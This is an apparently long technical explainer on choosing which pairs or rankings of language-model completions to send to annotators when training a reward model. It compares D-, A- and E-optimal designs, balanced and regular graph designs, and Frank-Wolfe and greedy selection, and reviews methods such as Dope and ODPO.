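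The criteria stop agreeing when there are about as many comparisons as items. Connecting v items takes at least v − 1 comparisons, and every connected design of that size is a tree. All trees are equally good under D-optimality, but the best tree under both A- and E-optimality is the star, which compares one hub item with each of the others. With one more comparison, the D-optimal design is always a cycle. The A-optimal design is also a cycle for up to eight items. For nine or more, it compares most items only once, all with the same hub item. For 13 or more, it is a star with one extra comparison between two of the outer items.

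Here are the two designs for 16 completions, with one line for each of 16 comparisons:

| Design | Spanning trees | Average resistance, 1 ohm per line | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 16 | 2.83 | 0.15 |
| Star plus one comparison | 3 | 1.79 | 1 |

The star-like design needs 12% more labels to match the cycle on the D-criterion. The cycle needs 59% more labels to match the star-like design on the A-criterion, and more than six times as many on the E-criterion. A developer who chose the cycle for its determinant would give up a lot of precision on the average gap for a slightly smaller confidence ellipsoid.

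Statisticians were slow to accept that A-optimal designs can use treatments very unequally. Most were used to agricultural trials that repeated every treatment three or four times, and they believed good designs use all treatments about equally. When a computer search found such designs in 1980, some readers assumed the program had a bug. Geneticists found the same designs again in 2001, and Bailey and Cameron give proofs.

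These results assume that each comparison measures the difference between two items. With a single yes-or-no label on each of 16 pairs, the star-like design would never give finite estimates and the cycle almost never would, so a developer would need many votes per pair or a prior. The criteria also disagree less as the budget grows. Bailey and Cameron report then-unfinished work by Robert Johnson and Mark Walters suggesting that, beyond roughly three or four comparisons per item, A-optimal designs use all items almost equally.

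Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how the squared error of the scores grows with the number of items, under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone. Doubling the number of items without adding labels increases the worst-case error about fourfold for a star or a design that compares all pairs, and at least eightfold for a path or a cycle. In their simulations with Thurstone labels, the star and the all-pairs design had the lowest errors, and the path was among the worst. D-optimality would not have distinguished the star from the path, because the determinant is the same for both when they have the same number of items.

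### The units of an embedding

The scale of an embedding is arbitrary. If we multiply one feature by ten and divide its weight by ten, every reward and every win rate stays the same. A good rule for choosing pairs should pick the same pairs after such a change.

D-optimality ranks designs the same way after any invertible linear transformation of the features. If a matrix T transforms the features, the information matrix M becomes T M Tᵀ, and its determinant is multiplied by det(T)², which is the same for every design. The rankings under A- and E-optimality can change.

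Suppose half the candidate pairs differ by one unit in the first feature only, the other half differ by one unit in the second only, and all are ties. All three criteria split the labels equally between the two groups. If the second feature is instead recorded in units a tenth as large, the completions are unchanged, but the pairs in the second group now differ by ten units. D-optimality still splits the labels equally, but A-optimality gives 91% of them to pairs that differ in the first feature, and E-optimality gives them 99%.

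Bailey and Cameron connect this with common practice in different fields. Agricultural researchers compare crop varieties, whose effects share one unit, so A-optimality is natural for them. Industrial statisticians vary quantities of different substances and have tended to prefer D-optimality. The scores of four completions share a unit, as the effects of crop varieties do, whereas the 4,096 coordinates of an embedding are more like quantities of different substances.

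A prior removes part of D's advantage because it specifies how large the weights are likely to be in particular units. In the earlier example with a prior variance of 4, a first label on either feature added 0.69 to the log-determinant. If the second feature is measured in units a tenth as large, a first label on a pair that differs in it adds 4.6. After that label, the best choice alternates between the two features, so the units distort the choice of only one label. With 175 labels and 4,096 features, however, most labels are the first in their direction, and the units can determine which directions get any labels. A developer who needs a prior should therefore standardise the features first or choose a prior that reflects their scale.

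### A criterion for a reward model

D-optimality is the most practical default for a reward model built on an embedding. A developer can change the units without changing the design, check the result with the equivalence theorem, and calculate the value of one more label with little compute. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which trains only the final reward layer on top of a frozen language model, calls D-optimality a common criterion and compares it with other selection methods.

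D-optimality's main weakness is that it favours extreme pairs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) explains that a D-optimal design corresponds to the smallest ellipsoid, centred at zero, that contains all the candidates' difference vectors. Every pair that receives labels lies on the surface of that ellipsoid, because its dᵢ must equal k. If a few completions are garbled or in the wrong language, their difference vectors may be the longest in the pool, and D would assign labels to them. D also gives equal weight to precision in every direction, including directions that hardly affect any reward the developer cares about.

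A-optimality is better when the errors have a common unit and the developer wants a small average error. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) compared criteria for choosing experiments to fit mechanistic models, without preference labels, and found evidence that favoured A-optimality over D-optimality. But it scored the criteria by root-mean-square parameter error, which A-optimality minimises, and it notes that a measure of volume would have favoured D-optimality.

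Developers can avoid the problem of units by averaging the variance of predicted reward gaps instead of the variance of the weights. They choose a set of pairs like those the reward model will score, then minimise the average of zᵀM⁻¹z over that set. Changing the units of the features leaves this average unchanged, and a few strange completions have little influence on it. For four completions with free scores, averaging over all six pairs ranks designs the same way as A-optimality.

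E is hard to use as a target when labels are few. If there are fewer labels than features and the prior has the same variance in every direction, E gives every design the same score, because the smallest eigenvalue always equals the prior's own value. E is also awkward to compute one pair at a time. Stanford's course slides replace it with w · zᵀΣz, where Σ is the current covariance of the weights. This substitute ranks pairs in the same order as D's gain, so a developer who uses it will choose the same pairs as with D.

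E-optimality is more useful in proofs and for checking a finished design. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses an E-optimal design to ensure that the data cover every direction, and fixes the scale by assuming that feature vectors have length at most 1. If a finished design has more labels than features, a very small eigenvalue means that the labels barely test some combination of weights. The developer can then check whether any realistic pair of completions differs along the corresponding eigenvector.

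All these criteria assume that the features stay fixed while the weights change. When developers train the whole network, the information matrix describes only a local approximation to the reward model, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have not fully studied how accurate such approximations are. A small confidence ellipsoid is also only a proxy for a good language model, so Han and colleagues, in their work on post-training pairs, weight errors by how much they harm the trained policy.

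## Balanced designs for a fixed set of completions

When every completion in a fixed set has its own free score, the design depends only on how often annotators compare each pair of completions, and no longer on an embedding. Agricultural statisticians faced the same problem with crop varieties, and their standard answer was to compare every pair equally often.

### Pairs, triples and larger groups

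A balanced incomplete block design puts v items into b blocks of k different items each, so that every pair of items appears together in the same number of blocks, λ. With blocks of two, this is a round robin in which each pair is compared λ times, so eight completions need 28λ labels.

With larger blocks, an annotator ranks several completions at a time. Seven completions fit into seven triples:

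1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2, 7-1-3

Each completion appears in three triples, and any two completions appear together in exactly one. An annotator needs 21 completion readings to rank all seven triples, and 42 to compare all 21 pairs separately.

A balanced design must include every pair of completions equally often, not just every completion. The triples 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5 and so on, wrapping back to 1, also use each completion three times, but completions 1 and 2 appear together twice and completions 1 and 4 never do. This design needs 6% more rankings than the balanced one to match it on the D-criterion, 14% more on A and 77% more on E.

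Balanced designs don't exist for every combination of parameters. If each item appears in r blocks, then bk = vr and r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1), because each appearance gives an item k − 1 partners. For eight completions in triples, these equations rule out any balanced design smaller than the full set of 56 triples. In groups of four, 14 rankings are enough, and every pair of completions appears together in three of them.

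### What a ranking is worth

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, the annotator picks the best of k completions with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), then picks the best of the rest in the same way until one is left. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* describes it as the option for feedback on more than two answers.

*Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) shows that a single choice from a group gives the same information as separate comparisons of every pair of members, where the comparison of i and j has weight pᵢpⱼ and pᵢ is the probability that the annotator picks i. For a group of two, this weight is p(1 − p).

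With three completions of equal reward, each probability is 1/3, so the first choice contributes 1/9 to each pair. The second choice is an ordinary pair label with a weight of 1/4, and it falls on each of the three pairs a third of the time, so it contributes an average of 1/12 to each. The total is 7/36 per pair, compared with 9/36 for a direct label. A ranking of three is therefore equivalent to 7/9 of a label on each pair, or about 2.33 pair labels in all.

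A ranking of three completions is worth less than three pair labels because the comparisons it implies are not independent. If the annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Three separate judgements of equally good completions would form a circle a quarter of the time. A developer who splits each ranking into three pairs and treats them as independent labels overestimates the information in the data by 29%. Under Thurstone's model, where the annotator ranks three noisy impressions, the same calculation gives 2.25 pair labels per ranking.

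The table extends the Plackett-Luce calculation to larger groups, still at equal rewards.

| Completions ranked | Pairs implied | Worth in pair labels | Worth per completion read | Worth if the annotator names only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.56 | 1.32 | 1.75 |

Rankings appear more efficient than separate pairs when reading takes up most of the labeling effort. Ranking the seven triples above gives about as much information as 16 pair labels, but takes 21 readings instead of 32. However, the table assumes that people rank eight long answers as carefully as they compare two, which is unlikely. Asking only for the best answer in a large group uses the reading inefficiently, since even choosing the best of eight gives less information than two pair labels.

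### Why balance is optimal at equal rewards

Each pair label adds its weight w to two diagonal entries of the information matrix M, which adds 2w to the sum of the eigenvalues. When all rewards are equal, every pair has the same weight, so n labels give a sum of 2wn whichever pairs they fall on. (In the earlier example with 12 labels on four completions, the eigenvalues summed to 6 in all four designs.) A designer can change only how this total is divided among the v − 1 non-zero eigenvalues.

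When the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed, making them equal maximises their product (D), minimises the sum of their reciprocals (A) and maximises the smallest eigenvalue (E). A round robin makes them all equal, so no other design with the same number of labels can do better on any of the three criteria. Bailey and Cameron credit Kshirsagar with the proof for A-optimality and Jack Kiefer with its extension to a family of criteria that includes D and E. Statisticians call a design universally optimal if it is best on every criterion in this family. Cakiroglu and Cameron (2019), in *Optimal BIBD-extended designs*, describe a wider class that in effect covers any measure that improves as the eigenvalues become more even.

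The argument doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Switching to the Thurstone model multiplies every information matrix at equal rewards by the same constant, so the best design stays the same. Balanced sets of rankings are optimal for the same reason, provided all the ranked groups are the same size.

In a round robin, indirect comparisons also make the estimates more precise. The variance of every estimated gap is (v − 1)/(wn), which is what a developer would get from v/2 times as many labels on that pair alone. With eight completions, each direct label is effectively worth four, because both completions in the pair are also compared with the other six.

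### When the best and worst should not meet

When rewards differ, pairs with larger reward gaps have lower weights, so the total information depends on which pairs the annotators compare. Three completions, numbered in order of reward, are enough to show this effect. Their pairs have weights w₁₂, w₂₃ and w₁₃.

Suppose half of the n labels go to pair 1-2 and half to pair 2-3. The two comparisons act as resistors in series, so the variance of the estimated gap between the best and the worst is (2/n)(1/w₁₂ + 1/w₂₃). The quantity that the equivalence theorem checks is then

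d₁₃ = n · w₁₃ · (2/n)(1/w₁₂ + 1/w₂₃) = 2w₁₃(1/w₁₂ + 1/w₂₃)

There are two unknowns, so the design is D-optimal if d₁₃ is at most 2, which means

1/w₁₃ ≥ 1/w₁₂ + 1/w₂₃

In electrical terms, annotators should skip the best-worst pair when a direct label on it has at least as much resistance as the route through the middle completion. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* gives the same inequality.

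For a reward gap Δ, 1/w is 2 + 2cosh(Δ), so if the two steps in reward both equal Δ, the condition reduces to cosh(Δ) ≥ (1 + √5)/2. The threshold is a step of about 1.06, at which each completion beats the next 74% of the time and the best beats the worst 89% of the time. Under the Thurstone model, the annotators should drop the best-worst pair once each completion beats the next about 78% of the time.

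| Step in reward | Win rate between neighbours | D-optimal share for the best-worst pair | D-efficiency of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 29% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 6% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 70% |

As the step increases, the best shares change quickly, but the number of extra labels needed if the shares are kept equal grows slowly. At a step of 1, the D-optimal design assigns almost no labels to the best-worst pair, yet a round robin needs only about 5% more labels than that design.

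Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, were the first to treat three items. They found that the structure of the locally optimal design, not just its exact shares, changes substantially with the rewards.

With more completions, wide gaps can reduce the design to v − 1 pairs, the fewest that connect all the completions. Statisticians call such a design saturated. *The semi-algebraic geometry* proves that a saturated D-optimal design is always a path, with equal shares on its pairs.

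The three-completion inequality explains why. If one completion is compared with two others that are never compared with each other, its reward must lie between theirs. Otherwise, the direct comparison would be worth making. One completion therefore cannot connect three others in this way, because at least two of them would both have higher rewards than it or both have lower ones. The comparisons must form a path from best to worst, with annotators comparing only neighbours. For equally spaced completions, the threshold is a reward gap of 1.06 between neighbours, regardless of the number of completions.

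Eight completions spaced that widely would span more than seven points, and the best would beat the worst 99.9% of the time. Few prompts are likely to produce such a range, so the D-optimal design will more often drop a few lopsided pairs than shrink to a path.

### Larger sets

The exact formulas in *The semi-algebraic geometry* are already long for four items, and its methods could not solve the five-item case in a reasonable time. Röttger and colleagues made larger cases manageable by solving for the variances of the gaps instead of the shares. With ten items and an annotator who picks the best of five, there are 252 possible groups but only 45 gaps. Their program found the optimal variances in about a quarter of a second on a laptop, then took 49 seconds to recover shares that produce them.

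They used it to test how well equal shares perform. In one simulation, a judge sees three of six items at a time and picks the best, so there are 20 possible triples. They drew the rewards from a normal distribution 1,000 times at each of four standard deviations. The second column of the table below converts each standard deviation into a median win rate for the better of two items.

| Standard deviation of rewards | Median win rate of the better item | Average efficiency of equal shares | Average number of triples in the D-optimal design |
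|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 99% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 72% | 89% | 11.3 |
| 1.5 | 81% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 87% | 54% | 5.9 |

So balance costs almost nothing when the items are close, and nearly doubles the number of labels when most contests are one-sided.

Röttger and colleagues also analysed 633 matches between 13 teams in cricket's Indian Premier League. They estimated that the strongest team would beat the weakest about 80% of the time, and that a round robin would still be 98.8% efficient. The actual schedule was 77.5% efficient, so uneven scheduling reduced efficiency far more than the differences between teams would have in a balanced schedule.

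Two balanced designs can also respond differently to the same reward gaps. The 20 triples of six items split into two sets of ten, each balanced. Both sets are optimal when the rewards are equal, but in another of the paper's examples their efficiencies diverged as the rewards spread out. At the widest spread, the D-optimal design used only four triples, all from one of the two sets. A developer cannot tell in advance which set that will be.

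### Balance as insurance

All these efficiencies compare a round robin with a design computed from the true rewards, which a developer usually doesn't know accurately before collecting labels.

A design based on a wrong guess of the order can be less efficient than one that ignores the order. For three completions with steps of 2, comparing only neighbours is 100% efficient, and the round robin is 77% efficient. But if the developer mistakes the best completion for the middle one, annotators will compare it with each of the other two, and efficiency falls to 41%. To match the round robin on average log-determinant, the developer has to identify the middle completion correctly about 71% of the time.

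Graßhoff and Schwabe propose maximin efficient designs for this situation. For each design, the developer finds the rewards at which its efficiency is lowest, then picks the design whose lowest efficiency is highest.

When nothing distinguishes the completions in advance, the round robin is the maximin design. If a design favours some pairs, renumbering the completions produces other designs that favour other pairs and have the same worst case. Averaging over all the renumberings gives every pair an equal share, and it cannot make the worst case worse because the log-determinant is concave in the shares. By the same argument, if the developer's prior treats all completions alike, equal shares maximise the expected log-determinant, however wide the gaps turn out to be.

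Counting spanning trees gives a lower bound on the D-efficiency of a round robin. A spanning tree has v − 1 lines, so their shares of the labels average at most 1/(v − 1) in any design. A round robin gives each line a share of 2/[v(v − 1)], so its D-efficiency is never below 2/v, which is 67% for three completions, 50% for four and 25% for eight. *The semi-algebraic geometry* likewise finds that equal shares can need twice as many labels as the best design. Efficiency approaches these limits only when the result of nearly every comparison is almost certain in advance.

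### When a round robin is too expensive

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of completions. Sixteen completions make 120 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. When there are fewer labels than pairs, the usual substitute for a balanced design is a regular graph design, in which every completion appears equally often and the label counts of any two pairs differ by at most one.

For eight completions and 12 labels, the best regular design is what Bailey and Cameron call the Möbius ladder. The completions are arranged in a circle, and annotators compare each one with its two neighbours and the one directly opposite. With 16 labels, the best design splits the completions into two groups of four and compares every member of one group with every member of the other. Bailey and Cameron cite a theorem of Cheng's that this design is optimal under the D, A and E criteria. The table shows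 how much a label in each design is worth relative to a label in a full round robin, when all completions have equal rewards.

| Design for eight completions | Pairs compared | By D | By A | By E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of neighbours | 8 | 79% | 58% | 26% |
| Möbius ladder | 12 | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Two groups of four | 16 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| Round robin | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit of balance comes from the first dozen pairs. Johnson and Walters's work also suggests that, above their threshold of three or four comparisons per item, a random near-regular graph is probably close to A-optimal. A developer may therefore not need to search for the best graph, as long as every completion appears about equally often. Choosing pairs at random doesn't ensure this. Twelve different pairs drawn at random from the 28 have about an 8% chance of leaving out at least one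 completion.

A developer may also have a few labels left over after a full round robin. Cakiroglu and Cameron studied this case for v − 1 or v extra pairs. The A- and D-optimal designs differ when the extra pairs are used alone, but the same design is best under both criteria when the pairs are added to complete round robins. With 16 completions, for example, a star-like design is A-optimal alone, but after a round robin, a cycle gives an average gap variance about 2% lower than the star-like design does. So leftover labels should go to as many different completions as possible.

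How much the choice of graph matters depends on what the developer wants to predict. Shah and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated score gaps, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. Under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, this error is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of labels for any connected graph. The choice of graph does affect the error in the scores themselves, and therefore in the estimated gaps for pairs that nobody compared.

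Sparse designs also rely more heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. In the two-groups design, no annotator ever compares two completions from the same group, so the model estimates the gap between them entirely from their results against the other group. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies estimation under the weaker assumption that the items have a true order and the better one is more likely to win. Given unlimited labels, a connected graph is enough for the parametric models, but under the weaker assumption some connected graphs never yield a reliable answer, including those with a large set of items that are never compared with each other. For example, if two completions both beat a third 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that they are equally good, while the weaker assumption implies nothing about which is better. A developer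 who doubts the Bradley-Terry model therefore has a reason to pay for more direct comparisons.

Another way to save labels is to describe the items by features, so that one comparison informs predictions about many others. *Experimental Design Under the Bradley-Terry Model* (Guo, Tian and colleagues, 2018) did this with 100 retinal images, each described by 156 measurements. Five experts had compared the images for disease severity, giving 29,705 judgements that covered all 4,950 pairs. The study started with diagnoses of some images and added comparisons one at a time, choosing the pair that most improved a given criterion. The four criteria tested included D-optimality.

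On this dataset, as well as on sushi preferences and simulated data, adding as few as 15 comparisons increased the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one) by up to 13%. The selection methods also outperformed random selection at several noise levels. However, they had a starting estimate from the existing diagnoses, which a developer with no labels would lack. A follow-up, *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), reorganised the calculation to search 100 million candidate pairs in under an hour.

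### Fixed sets in post-training

The set is most clearly fixed when a developer wants to rank models, such as six checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) or several models that could supply completions. The items are the models, and each label compares their completions to the same prompt.

With 1,500 labels, a round robin of six checkpoints gives each pair 100. If the checkpoints are about equally good, estimating a pair's win rate from all 1,500 labels instead of its own 100 reduces the 95% margin of error from 9.8 to 5.7 percentage points. This improvement depends on each checkpoint having one overall score. The estimate could be misleading if one checkpoint is better at code and another at prose, so each pair should get the same mix of prompts.

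Successive checkpoints are usually close in quality, which favours a round robin. Source models can differ greatly in quality, and the developer often knows their order in advance. It takes few labels to find out whether a model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. If the aim is to estimate how good each model is, additional labels are more useful for comparing models of similar size.

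A fixed set also arises when many completions of one prompt each get several labels, such as when a developer builds a test set with a reliable ranking for each prompt. But ordinary preference data usually has one label per prompt, so there is no comparison graph to balance within the prompt.

Balance is still possible across prompts. Suppose eight different models each write one completion for each of 175 prompts. There are 28 pairs of models, so annotators can compare every pair on six prompts, which uses 168 prompts. The developer can choose the other seven comparisons so that no model appears in more than two of them. If there are at least 28 prompts of each type, such as code, advice and fiction, annotators can compare every pair within each type. Otherwise one pair might be compared only on code, and the developer could not tell from the labels whether the winner was better in general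 or only at programming. The developer can balance the order in which annotators see the two completions in the same way.

If all eight completions for a prompt come from the same model with the same settings, the numbers 1 to 8 are arbitrary, and every pair is equally good to label before anyone looks at the text. One pair can be more informative than another only because of what the completions contain, and a label on one prompt can help with the next prompt only through features that their completions share.

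## Computing a design over many prompts from embeddings

When each completion has its own free score, labels from one prompt don't help estimate the scores for another. A reward model built on an embedding can use labels across prompts because it applies the same weights η to every prompt. If annotators prefer the more thorough of two chemistry answers, their label also raises the predicted reward of a thorough cover letter.

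Suppose the embedding has two features, thoroughness and warmth, each weight has a prior variance of 4, and all pairs are near-ties. Annotators label a pair in which one completion is one unit higher on both features, which reduces the variance of that pair's reward gap from 8 to 2.67. The same label also reduces the variance of the gap for a pair from another prompt that differs by one unit in thoroughness alone, from 4 to 2.67, although nobody has compared those two completions. It doesn't help with a pair in which one completion is one unit more thorough and the other is one unit warmer, because it gives information only about the sum of the two weights.

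The number of unknowns now equals the number of features, however many completions there are. For 2,000 prompts with eight completions each, using 100 features reduces the number of unknowns from 14,000 with free scores to 100.

### From completions to a batch of pairs

A developer can compute a design of this kind in five steps:

1. Generate several completions for each prompt and turn each into a feature vector. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, suggest a small text encoder such as BERT, or the trained language model with its last layer removed.
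2. Subtract the feature vectors of completions to the same prompt. The 2,000 prompts above give 56,000 difference vectors.
3. Find the shares Dᵢ that maximise the logarithm of the determinant of V = Σ Dᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.
4. Turn the shares into whole numbers of labels.
5. Send the whole batch to annotators, then fit η once.

The matrix V omits win-rate weights because the developer doesn't know the win rates yet and treats every pair as a tie. The log-determinant is concave in the shares, so a computer can approach the maximum without getting stuck at a lower local maximum.

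### Frank-Wolfe

The standard method for the third step is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which improves the shares one pair at a time. At each step the computer calculates

dᵢ = zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ

for every candidate. With equal weights, this is the same dᵢ that the equivalence theorem checks. The computer finds the pair with the largest dᵢ, moves a fraction γ of all the labels to it, and shrinks the other shares in proportion. If there are k features, the best fraction is

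γ = (dᵢ − k) / [k(dᵢ − 1)]

The algorithm stops when the largest dᵢ is close enough to k.

In a small example, three candidate pairs have difference vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the first two start with half the labels each. Then dᵢ is 2 for each of the first two pairs and 4 for the third. With k = 2, γ is 1/3, so the update moves a third of the labels to the third pair, and each pair ends up with a third. The determinant rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and every dᵢ is now 2, equal to k, so the design is D-optimal after one step, though real pools take many more.

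Each step adds at most one new pair to the design, so a developer who starts from a few pairs ends with a short list. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, give this as a reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe to ordinary gradient methods. The main drawback of Frank-Wolfe is that every step has to examine every candidate. This is manageable for 56,000 pairs, but much harder for the 75 million possible groups when annotators rank five answers at a time from a set of 100. To reduce this work, the paper's version examines only a random sample of groups at each step and updates the inverse of V instead of recomputing it.

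### Rounding the shares

If a design splits ten labels equally among three pairs, each pair gets 3.33 labels. Scheid and colleagues round each number up, so each pair gets 4 labels and the total rises to 12.

Some D-optimal design uses at most k(k + 1)/2 pairs, where k is the number of features, so rounding it up adds at most that many labels. A symmetric matrix with k rows has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries. If more pairs than that have positive shares, some combination of their matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ must cancel to zero. The developer can shift shares along that combination, leaving V unchanged, until one share reaches zero. Repeating this brings the number of pairs down to the limit. For 100 features the limit is 5,050, which is small compared with a budget of 100,000 labels but ten times a budget of 500.

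The pseudocode of Scheid and colleagues starts Frank-Wolfe with an equal share for every candidate in the pool. Later steps shrink these shares but never bring them to zero, so following the rounding rule literally would mean labeling every candidate at least once. A developer can avoid this by starting from a few pairs or by dropping the negligible shares before rounding.

One can also draw the pairs at random with probabilities equal to their shares, as Han and colleagues do. This keeps to the budget exactly, but a small batch can differ considerably from the design.

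### Greedy selection

Greedy selection avoids rounding because it picks whole labels from the start. At each step the computer adds the label that raises the determinant the most. By the earlier formula for the gain in log-determinant, one label multiplies the determinant of the information matrix M by

1 + w · zᵀM⁻¹z

Suppose M is diag(4, 1), so earlier labels carry four times as much information about the first weight as about the second. Suppose also that every new label has weight 1/4 and that the candidates are the same three pairs as before.

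| Difference vector | Factor for the next label | Factor for the label after that, if the first goes to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1.0625 | 1.060 |
| (0,1) | 1.25 | 1.202 |
| (1,1) | 1.3125 | 1.238 |

A label on (0,1) is more informative than one on (1,0) because the second weight is less certain. The pair (1,1) ranks first partly because it gives information about both weights and partly because its difference vector is longer. If we shrink that vector to length 1, its factor drops to 1.16 and (0,1) ranks first. If annotators can label the same pair repeatedly, the first four labels go to (1,1) before (0,1) catches up.

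All three factors are lower in the last column. A label never adds more to the log-determinant after other labels than it would have added before them. Because of this property, called submodularity, greedy selection of n labels achieves at least 63% of the gain of the best possible set of n. At any point, adding that whole set to the labels already chosen would at least close the remaining gap to its gain, so one of its labels must close at least 1/n of the gap. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After n steps, at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or 37%.

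The 63% guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant, so it is weaker for the determinant itself. If the best set multiplies the determinant by 1,000, greedy selection is guaranteed only to multiply it by at least 79. That is the worst case, and in the small example above greedy selection finds the best two labels.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues select pairs greedily and stop collecting labels once the determinant is as large as it would be if annotators had labelled every pair in the batch once. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with artificial preferences, this method cut the number of labels considerably and performed best of the three versions they tested.

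*DOG-DPO* (2026) uses the same greedy rule to choose training data for safety. Its candidates already have labels, so the method reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of annotation.

### Dope

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, introduced Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation), an early application to language-model data. Each candidate is a question with a list of answers, and an annotator ranks the whole list. A list of five answers contains ten pairs, so it contributes ten difference vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Aᵢ.

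The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem covers single vectors, so Mukherjee and colleagues proved a version for matrices. With V = Σ Dᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ, the trace tr(AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ) replaces dᵢ. A design maximises the determinant of V exactly when the largest trace over all the lists equals k, its lowest possible value.

Up to a constant, the trace is the sum of the prediction variances over all pairs in a list. A design that maximises the determinant thus also minimises this sum for the worst-predicted list. The limit on size also carries over, so some optimal design uses at most k(k + 1)/2 lists, even if the pool is infinite.

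To run Dope, a developer computes the design, draws n lists according to it, collects the rankings, fits a Plackett-Luce model and sorts every list by estimated reward. The paper bounds the largest total squared error over the pairs of any one list. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most a constant times

K⁶ · [k² + k · log(1/δ)] / n

where K is the number of answers per list. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about four times as many labels for the same guarantee. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the dependence on K may be looser than necessary, and they do not prove that no other method could do better.

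They also give an example in which random selection does much worse. A version adapted to comparisons has 2,000 questions with two answers each. In 1,999 of them, the answers differ in the same way. In the last one, the difference involves a feature found nowhere else. Random selection with 500 labels has only a 22% chance of including that last question, while a D-optimal design gives it half the labels.

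Real questions are much less uniform than this, so the paper also tested Dope on two public datasets, taking 2,000 questions from each:

| | Nectar | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 5 | 2 |
| Features | 100 | 36 |
| Rounds for the closest baseline to reach its lowest ranking loss | 500 | 1,000 |
| Rounds for Dope to match it | 150 | 300 |

A round is one ranking of a list. The ranking loss is the average number of answer pairs per question that the fitted model misorders. The baselines were random selection, two simpler designs that represent each list by the average of its answers, and APO, which repeatedly picks the pair whose predicted gap is most uncertain. APO was the closest baseline on Nectar, and random selection was among the closest on the Anthropic data.

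Mukherjee and colleagues embedded each question and each answer in 768 dimensions, then randomly projected each embedding to ten dimensions for Nectar and six for Anthropic. They multiplied every question coordinate by every answer coordinate to get 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic. These products let the effect of an answer's feature depend on the question, so a label is informative mostly about questions similar to its own.

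The savings are large, but the labels in these experiments were simulated. The researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model to each dataset's existing feedback and used it to generate every new ranking. The true reward was therefore linear in the same features that the design used, and the noise followed the model that the estimator assumed. The results show that the method works on embeddings with a realistic spread when its assumptions hold. They do not show how much information about people's preferences is kept after a random projection to six dimensions.

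Each Nectar round also gives more information than a single pair label. By the Plackett-Luce calculation for equal rewards, a ranking of five answers gives as much information as 5.4 pair labels, so 150 rounds correspond to about 800 pair labels.

In a test on 400 artificial questions with 36 features and no real text, Dope did as well after 60 rounds as the baselines did after 100. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* later compared D-optimal selection with other rules on frozen embeddings of the Anthropic data.

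### How good a fixed design can be

Scheid and colleagues studied pairs instead of lists and asked whether any method could beat a D-optimal design. Their method, ODPO (optimal design for policy optimization), follows the five steps above and uses Frank-Wolfe to compute the shares.

They measure the result by simple regret. For each prompt, the developer picks the completion with the highest estimated reward. The regret is the largest gap, over all prompts, between the true reward of the best completion and that of the pick. Because only the final picks count, having annotators compare two bad completions does no harm, provided the labels are informative.

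If the feature vectors and η all have length at most 1 and there are at least k² labels, the expected regret of ODPO is at most a constant times k/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. For any method, there is also provably some set of completions and some η for which the regret is at least a smaller constant times k/√n. No method can therefore improve on ODPO's worst-case regret by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

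The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the upper bound is about 75, although the regret can't exceed 2 under these assumptions. The bound falls below 2 only at around 33 million labels. The theorem also requires at least k² labels, which is about 17 million with 4,096 features. It is therefore useful for showing that halving the regret takes about four times as many labels, but not for planning a budget.

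Worst-case optimality also doesn't guarantee that a design beats random selection on a particular pool. In the hard case that Scheid and colleagues construct for their proof, the completions are spread evenly in every direction, and random selection needs only about twice as many labels as the optimal design to reach the same worst prediction variance. A design helps much more when the pool is lopsided, as in the example with one unusual question. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments.

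They do give a reason for collecting the whole pool before choosing any pairs. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time, and the developer must choose a pair from each before seeing the next. The completions differ only in one feature for every prompt but the last, and only in a second feature for the last. The developer gets a single label on the second feature however long the sequence is, so no method can guarantee a small regret. A developer who had seen the whole pool first could have used half the labels on that last prompt.

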